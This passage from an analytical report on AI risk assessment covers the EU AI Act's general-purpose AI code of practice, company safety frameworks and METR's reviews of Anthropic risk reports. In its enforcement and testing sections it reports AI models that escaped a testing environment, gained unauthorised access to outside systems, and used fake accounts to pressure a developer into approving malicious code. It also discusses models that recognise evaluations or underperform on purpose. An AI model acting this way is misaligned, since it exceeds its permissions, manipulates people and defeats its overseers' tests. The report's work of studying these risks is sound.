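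HUDERIA lets users choose how to combine the four variables. It suggests that they consider a formula, a matrix or a set of rules, and that their choice may account for both grave harm to a few people and mild harm to many. Users may also reorder or omit parts of HUDERIA. Two agencies could therefore rate every variable identically and still rank the risks differently.

HUDERIA is more definite than NIST's framework about whether to use a system at all. Assessors consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether the use is incompatible with human rights. If it is incompatible, they need not continue the assessment. This allows for the view that no benefit can justify some interferences with rights, though assessors must recognise such cases themselves.

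### Combining estimates with legal tests

Some researchers have tried to build the legal test into the risk model. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that the AI Act treats risk as a fixed property of broad types of use and neglects how sources of danger interact with the people exposed to them. They borrow a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which risk depends on four determinants. The damage from a flood, for example, depends on the flood itself, who lives by the river, how well they can cope and what the authorities do.

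In the housing case, the hazard is a model that undervalues forms written in a second language. The exposure is the 1,000 people who submit such forms, and the vulnerability is greatest among families with no savings and nobody to help them appeal. The responses include appeals and rereading the forms. An assessor would also look at what drives each determinant and at outside risks, such as a rise in rents that makes every wrongful refusal more damaging. This describes the danger better than a single likelihood rating, but it requires more data.

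Novelli and colleagues then add a proportionality test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whose "Weight Formula" they consider promising for fundamental rights impact assessments. If both sides of a conflict matter equally in the abstract, the formula reduces to:

weight = (seriousness of the interference × reliability of the evidence) ÷ (importance of the aim × reliability of the evidence)

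Seriousness and importance can be 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), and reliability can be 1, ½ or ¼. The right prevails if the result is above 1. Suppose the agency rates the unequal refusals as serious (4) on plausible evidence (½), and faster decisions as moderately important (2) on certain evidence (1). The result is (4 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1, a tie. If another assessor rates the refusals as moderate (2), the result is ½ and the agency may go ahead.

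The formula makes the legal test more like a risk estimate, because weak evidence reduces the weight of an interference much as a low probability reduces a risk. As with other rating scales, a disagreement of one step can reverse the verdict. The formula is mainly useful for showing where two assessors disagree.

Novelli and colleagues also use the test for a different purpose than a court would. They check whether an AI system belongs in its risk category by weighing the values it affects against the burden that safety rules place on those same values. This could help a company challenge a "high-risk" label. A judge in a discrimination case would instead examine the burden on the applicants.

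Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and Carnegie Mellon University also combine the two perspectives in *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*. Their framework considers risks together with the protection of rights, the legitimate purposes of providers and deployers, and the cost of regulation. They conclude that the way someone quantifies a risk directly affects how the AI Act classifies a system and which rules apply. If providers and deployers quantify the risk themselves, they may engage in "risk hacking" by choosing the measure that produces the lightest duties.

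The housing system's higher error rate for second-language applicants causes 20 extra wrongful refusals a year. The vendor could accurately describe this harm as affecting 0.2 percent of all applicants, as a gap of two percentage points in error rates, or as a threefold difference in those rates. A vendor that wanted a low rating would report the first figure.

The draft European standard prEN 18228 could limit this freedom. According to ETUC, it covers fundamental rights in the same process as health and safety, with particular attention to vulnerable people. Its annex C also deals with these rights. But the standard leaves the limits to providers, so each must still decide how large a gap between groups it will accept.

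### What providers and deployers assess in practice

FRA carried out 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, with examples from five EU countries. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias.

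Of the eight providers and deployers in public benefits, five raised discrimination without prompting and five raised privacy or data protection. None mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, the right most directly affected when benefits are wrongly refused. Likewise, nobody in education mentioned the right to education. People who do not think of a right will not estimate the risk to it, whichever scale they use.

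The sample was small, and the legal duties did not yet apply, so the lack of structure is not surprising. Several interviewees asked for templates and training. Still, FRA had found a similar focus on data protection and technical matters in 2020. Awareness of discrimination had grown since then but had not necessarily led to better assessments.

Even when organisations assess a system, they may not agree on the result. One deployer of software that rates prisoners' risk of violence or reoffending told FRA that two audits had found no bias, but an expert said the system appeared to give Roma prisoners higher risk levels. A company that used AI in recruitment had learned to choose a bias measure that was easy to explain, but said that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories".

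An assessment can be useful even without an agreed measure. One expert recalled the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The expert said that nobody seemed to have asked whether the authorities' system violated fundamental rights, and that anyone who had asked would probably have decided not to use it.

Many organisations also lack the data to detect discrimination. One recruitment company used nationality as a substitute for ethnicity because CVs rarely state ethnicity, and interviewees in public benefits said they had no information on sensitive characteristics or did not know how to handle it. The housing agency can compare its two groups only because it records which applicants use a second language. Without that record, it would know only that it had wrongly refused 120 of 10,000 applicants, or 1.2 percent, and could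 not detect a gap between the groups.

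## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The housing vendor might build its ranking system on another company's general-purpose AI model, which other customers use to write software, tutor students or draft letters. The vendor would still have to manage the ranking system's risks under Article 9. If the model is among the most capable on the market, the company that made it has separate duties under Article 55. The European Parliament says the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

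Article 55 requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Like Article 9, it gives no method for doing so. The EU instead has a voluntary code of practice, which 13 independent experts developed with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers systemic risk (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

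### A model without an intended purpose

Product-safety methods begin with what a product is for. The maker of a drug pump knows hospitals will use the pump to give patients drugs, so it can list the ways a dose could go wrong. The housing vendor can do the same for a ranking. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model has customers in almost every trade and cannot list all the ways those customers will use it, let alone the ways each use could fail. Jackson and colleagues add that current methods cannot handle the number of variables or the ways they interact.

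The harm a model causes depends on who uses it and for what, as well as on its abilities. Providers mostly cannot see this use, so treating each ability as a hazard is not enough to assess the risk. The code therefore starts with a few very large harms and has providers work out how their model could contribute to them.

### Identifying the risks

The *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every provider that follows it to assess four "specified" systemic risks. The model could help people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. It could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. It could manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers. The fourth risk is that humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

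Providers must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then judge for themselves which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

Suppose hundreds of benefit agencies use ranking systems built on the same model, and the model undervalues forms written in a second language. Two providers could reach opposite but defensible conclusions about whether this is a systemic risk. One might list it because a single flaw harms people across the EU, while the other might leave it out because much weaker models make the same mistake, so the risk is not specific to the most capable ones.

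For each risk on its list, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate".

### Gathering evidence

Some of the evidence is independent of the particular model and comes from incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and reviews of what competing models can do. The rest comes from testing the model and monitoring it after release.

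The code sets fairly demanding standards for tests. Results must be reproducible and hold outside the test. Testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as a realistic attacker could, because a model that fails a task with a careless prompt may succeed with better tools. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. After release, the provider must usually give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

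But the code does not say which tests to run. Its examples include question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm. One provider might give its model 200 questions about hacking, while another has its model attack 20 practice networks. A model could do well on the questions and badly on the networks, so the results would be hard to compare. The requirement that results hold outside the test should rule out the questions if they predict little about real attacks, but someone has to judge how much they predict.

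The code allows a lighter assessment for a model that the provider treats as "similarly safe" to an older one. To qualify, the model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the provider must foresee no new way for it to cause harm. These conditions limit the build-up of small increases in marginal risk, because a clearly more capable model does not qualify. The older model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. However, this means that a model from before that date can serve as a safe reference without a full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

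### Modelling and estimating

Risk modelling means tracing the steps from an AI model to a harm. In a cyberattack, for example, the AI model might find a flaw, the flaw might lead to a working attack, and the attack might leave a benefit agency unable to pay anyone for a month. The code requires providers to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods and to build on their scenarios and evidence. It does not specify what a risk model should look like.

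Providers must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, again with state-of-the-art methods, but they choose the format. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a risk matrix, or a pair of numerical ranges.

Suppose one provider calls a cyber risk "moderate". Another, with the same evidence, estimates a 1 to 5 percent chance per year of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage, or an expected loss of €10 million to €500 million a year. The numerical estimate is very uncertain, but outsiders can see how uncertain it is and later compare it with what happened. They can do little with "moderate" unless the provider defines it.

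The code's glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", contrary to what Jackson and colleagues say. But the definition does not specify which methods of modelling or estimation qualify. The draft European standard for high-risk systems at least refers to generally accepted practice, whereas the code calls for providers to go beyond best practice when the field has not agreed on what best practice is.

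### Deciding what is acceptable

The provider writes its acceptance criteria into a safety framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risk. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider must explain why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable and add a safety margin for testing errors, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

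The provider may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary delay, restrict or withdraw the model. This is a clearer stopping rule than the one in NIST's framework, but the provider sets the risk tiers and the safety margin itself.

Suppose two providers run the same 20 practice attacks on equally capable models, and both require extra safeguards at 15 successes.

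| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the model completes | 12 | 12 |
| Tier that requires extra safeguards | 15 | 15 |
| Safety margin | 2 | 4 |
| Safeguards required from | 13 | 11 |
| Verdict | Release now | Add safeguards first |

Both providers have a measurable tier and a margin, and the code says only that the margin must be "appropriate". They could disagree even more if they also chose different tests and tiers.

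The code is much more precise about security. Providers must protect their models against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. That description is specific enough that two security teams could plan for the same attacker. The code has no comparable figure for how much risk to the public is acceptable.

Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company that sets its criteria in advance cannot simply change them when it wants to release a model. The company can still update its framework, but it has to record what changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

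### The case for leaving methods open

The drafters did not prescribe methods because, as Samwald and colleagues write, finding the most effective ways to make these models safe remains an evolving challenge, and the code should encourage providers to improve on current practice. If a company achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, others should consider adopting its approach. If the code had named one hacking test in 2025, it might already be out of date, because a test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a safer one.

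One objection to the code is that each company defines its own test and has a reason to choose one that its model will pass. The AI Office can question that choice, but there is no agreed method it can require the company to use.

The code lets each provider choose both its method for assessing risk and its limit on acceptable risk. The argument for flexibility is stronger for methods than for limits. American aviation's limit on catastrophic failures, for example, can stay the same while engineers improve how they estimate failure rates. But a common limit for AI would be hard to enforce while nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Every provider could start by reporting results on a few common tests as well as its own, so that outsiders could compare models even if the companies chose different criteria.

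### How the list of harms changed

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The first two included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the third moved it to a list of additional risks for providers to consider. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based a template for company frameworks mainly on the third draft, and the template lists the same four risks as the final code.

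The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable also changed between drafts. Under the second draft, providers were to state when they would stop developing or deploying a model because they could not keep its risk below an "unacceptable level", according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). Under the third, they were to define the criteria for judging whether safeguards had made a risk acceptable. The third draft also dropped key performance indicators to give providers more flexibility (Lexis+, 2025). The final code still lets providers choose their criteria but requires the tiers, justification and margin described above.

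| Version | Discrimination | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | A main systemic risk | The provider, by stating when it would stop |
| Third draft, March 2025 | An additional risk to consider | The provider, by defining acceptance criteria |
| Final code, July 2025 | An example to draw on when looking for further risks | The provider, with measurable tiers and a safety margin |

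Companies wanted a lighter text. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, reports that the code came out later than planned, while companies were complaining that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters said they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying. That draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final code has ten. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the draft's commitments with what companies already did.

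Others thought the list had become too short. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act objected to making it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text does not restore discrimination to the fixed list, but it does require providers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

### Which harms count

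The best argument for the short list is that the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most capable models. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also wanted the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models. Discrimination by a ranking system, for example, is an older problem that other laws already cover.

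Raman and colleagues criticise the same narrow focus in companies' own frameworks. They argue that focusing on the misuse of advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities draws effort away from present hazards. They say it also leaves out slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms, and lets the industry avoid responsibility for them.

The housing case supports both sides. A gap between refusal rates of 3 and 1 percent appears only when an agency uses the system on its own applicants, so the vendor and the agency can measure it better than the model's provider can. But if the flaw is in the underlying model, every vendor that builds on that model inherits it, and the provider may be the only one able to retrain the model. The code does not clearly require the provider to check for such a flaw.

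Even the longest draft list was far shorter than the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published classifications. The repository's first version, from 2024, had 777 entries from 43 documents. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap, and take the repository's breadth as a sign that AI risks are less standardised than those in other fields. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents, one of which is the EU code.

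No provider could study all 777 entries in depth. At two weeks each, they would take about thirty years, compared with two months for the code's four risks. Merging duplicates would help, but somebody would still have to decide which entries describe the same risk and which matter most.

Raman and colleagues decided against recommending an exhaustive taxonomy. In November 2024 they had based their categories on abilities that malicious users could exploit. After a workshop, written comments and the second draft of the EU code, they widened their scope to include other harms. Their eight categories cover the code's four and add deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

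They do not offer these eight as a universal list. They think the choice of categories has to be subjective, and that no common definition, scale or policy settles which risks are intolerable. The categories also overlap, since a highly autonomous model could help with a cyberattack. They recommend that people from several fields combine existing approaches instead. This seems realistic, but two groups could follow their advice and assess different harms.

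### California and New York

Laws in two American states cover a narrower set of harms. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks and which thresholds they use. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and they must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

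Unlike the European code, SB 53 sets a threshold for severity. This settles some arguments about which harms count, since a biased ranking system would almost never qualify. But the law describes probability only in words, as a "foreseeable and material" risk. Two developers could agree that an attack using their models might cost $2 billion but disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is material. Both SB 53 and the code require companies to disclose their methods but don't specify which methods to use.

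### Who signed the code

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the European code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Meta had said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

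Most leading Western developers therefore support the code, although, as with NIST's framework, they agreed on a process but not on a limit.

Signing the code also brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The Commission considers the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues write that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. The first standard for high-risk systems took more than three years from request to publication, so a standard for general-purpose models is probably years away.

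### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff then (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A year earlier, the code's chairs had supported a proposal for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

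On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty providers.

Two incidents from the summer became the first real test of the rules. An OpenAI agent, a model that can act on its own through a computer, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU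 AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

In September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

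Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The code, however, asks signatories to manage risk during development as well as after release. In the lab incidents, the tests that should have measured the risk caused the harm, so a provider that applied its acceptance criteria only just before release would have applied them too late.

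The European Commission has also begun to publish help with interpreting the code. On 28 October it released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which explains who within a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The report distinguishes overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works, and it includes a checklist for assigning these roles. This should make it easier to find out who accepted a risk, but the report does not cover how to estimate risk or how much risk is acceptable.

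The AI Office could do more on those questions than any single company because it receives the signatories' frameworks and model reports. It could compare where companies set their tiers and margins, ask those with the loosest criteria to justify them, and publish what it learns without revealing trade secrets.

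## The safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves

Some companies wrote safety frameworks long before the European code required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised to write their own, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

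Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider an unmitigated risk "intolerable". According to the law firm Freshfields, a company would not develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The thresholds resemble the limits in the nuclear industry, except that each company sets its own. The UK Government announced that 27 nations at the same summit had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, but companies still write their own.

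### How a capability threshold works

The Seoul commitments concern risk, but most companies set their thresholds by what a model can do. They begin with a threat scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help. The company works out which abilities a model would need for this and tests for them. If the model has them, it has crossed the threshold, and the company must add safeguards.

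Anthropic has gone through all these steps for chemical and biological weapons. It considered an attack by people with fairly modest resources and expertise. If a model could help them enough, the policy required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers immediately, slower monitoring afterwards, and a quick response when someone finds a way around the filters. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

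Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters, and some other companies now use similar ones. A capability threshold is also easier to apply than an event tree, because the assessor only has to estimate whether the model would help someone build a weapon, not how many people want to build one.

### Three wordings for biological misuse

The three best-known frameworks each have a threshold for models that could help non-experts make biological weapons. The table compares Anthropic's wording, as *CB Threat Models* gives it, with OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

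| Company | Who gets help | How much help | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" | Getting and using chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
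| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | "Uplift" in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a "severe" scale |

Suppose a company asks 200 volunteers with science degrees to carry out a harmless laboratory task that takes similar skills. Half of them use only the internet, and five succeed. The other half also use the model, and ten succeed. Under any of the three thresholds, one assessor could call the model's help significant because the success rate doubled, and another could say it is not significant because 90 of the 100 people with the model still failed.

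The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. If the first group could also use last year's model and nine of them succeeded, the new model's contribution would fall to one success in a hundred. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 rules out this comparison. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the usual definition of risk because it refers to expected harm. But an assessor who took it literally would have to estimate expected harm, which capability thresholds let companies avoid doing.

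Revisions have not removed the vague terms. An older Anthropic threshold, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, used the same words, "significantly help".

After more than two years of using thresholds, Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous.

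When Anthropic has been unsure whether a model had crossed a risk threshold, it has applied the stricter safeguards. That is sensible, but it is one company's habit, and a rival with the same results could conclude that its model had not crossed the threshold. An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias companies towards that conclusion, and that intermediate warning levels would help by making companies act on weaker evidence.

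### Why a test of ability is not an estimate of risk

Even a perfect test of a model's ability would leave out most of what determines the risk. Suppose criminals try 200 times a year to break into the payment systems of benefit agencies, succeeding 2 percent of the time, and each success costs €3 million. A company's tests then correctly show that its new model would raise the success rate to 5 percent.

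| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Extra damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 4 | None |
| Filters deny the model's help to nine in ten attackers | 4.6 | €1.8 million |
| No filters | 10 | €18 million |
| No filters, and attempts rise to 2,000 because attacks are easier | 100 | €288 million |

The model has the same ability in the last three rows, but the extra damage in the last row is 160 times that in the second. A company that knows only the test result cannot tell which row it is in. It would also need to know how well its filters work, how attackers will respond, and how strong the agencies' own defences are. A threshold can still be useful as a prompt to look into these questions, but it becomes misleading when a company treats staying below it as proof that the risk is acceptable.

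### Why the tests themselves are hard to trust

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and a determined attacker may get the model to do more. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, a test that allows a single attempt will record a 20 percent success rate. With ten independent attempts, the model would succeed at least once 89 percent of the time. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It considered the resulting risk low and began to track such gaps.

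Models also become too capable for the tests to measure their limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a quick upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but could not find one. It still concluded, partly from past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. As tests become less informative, outside evaluators depend more on the company they are evaluating.

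New tests soon become too easy as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A team that spent six months building a harder test would find that the horizon had roughly tripled in the meantime. Laboratory trials have the same problem. Anthropic reports that more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

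One worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

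If training explains the change in scores, the risk has fallen, but if the change comes from models recognising that they are being tested, the risk may be the same and the test has become less useful. The scores look identical in both cases, so more tests of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

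### Grading the frameworks

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk management organisation SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after Seoul. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. The study used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard), and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

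The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures that risk. Treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks. The table shows the five highest scores and the lowest.

| Framework | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
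| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. Copying would help least with analysis and evaluation, where the combined best practices score only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none published probability or severity scores for the risks it identified.

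The low scores partly reflect how demanding the criteria are. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational and acknowledge that AI risk management is young. They also graded the documents rather than what companies do, so a company with good practices but a short document would score badly. A company can also do less than its document promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft of the framework. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

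The ranking also depends on weighting the four areas equally. Anthropic leads mostly because of its governance score. If analysis and evaluation counted for half of the total and the other areas for a sixth each, OpenAI would come first with 31.5 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 29.8, and Meta would overtake G42. With equal weights, a framework with full marks in the other three areas and none in analysis and evaluation would score 75 percent, more than twice the best real score, even though it didn't specify how much risk is acceptable. There is a good case for giving analysis and evaluation more weight, because governance can't make a company follow risk limits it hasn't set.

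The graders were not entirely independent either. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They disclose the help and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees can regrade the frameworks. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The two projects differ on which company manages risk better, though much of the difference arises because AI Lab Watch considered more than the frameworks.

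### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The study predates the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026. Under it, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that explains how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. These reports are much closer to a risk assessment than a list of thresholds is. METR has reviewed several of them, and its reviews are some of the best public evidence of how sound such assessments are.

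In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it.

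A small survey can miss something important. If a quarter of a company's staff would answer "yes" to a question, there is about a 6 percent chance that ten randomly chosen employees would all answer "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

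The August report covered a harder question, whether models might pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

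The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited stops holding as models improve. A company would then have to show that its safeguards work or that its models would not try to cause harm, and the reviewers found those parts of the case least convincing.

The argument in Anthropic's August report is hard to check because many of its eight main claims express likelihood in words. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Another is that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1 percent and 70 percent would put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. A reader who takes them to mean 5 percent and 55 percent would put it at 2.25 percent, more than seven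 times as high. Both could accept every claim and still disagree about whether the risk is low.

### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because progress could then outrun the safeguards. In February 2026, its policy described the threshold as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI abilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which AI abilities improve.

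The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from more computing power. If AI doubles what researchers achieve and computing power grows as before, total progress is only one and a half times as fast. The model would cross the threshold under the second reading but not the first.

By August, Anthropic had updated the threshold again, and its report covered models up to 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up research.

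METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it, so greater openness alone would not have produced a clear answer.

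Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis.

Acting on a forecast makes sense for an early warning, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But the forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result. A company that expected slower progress could look at the same models and decide it had not met the threshold, and nobody could prove it wrong until later.

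### Secrecy and commercial incentives

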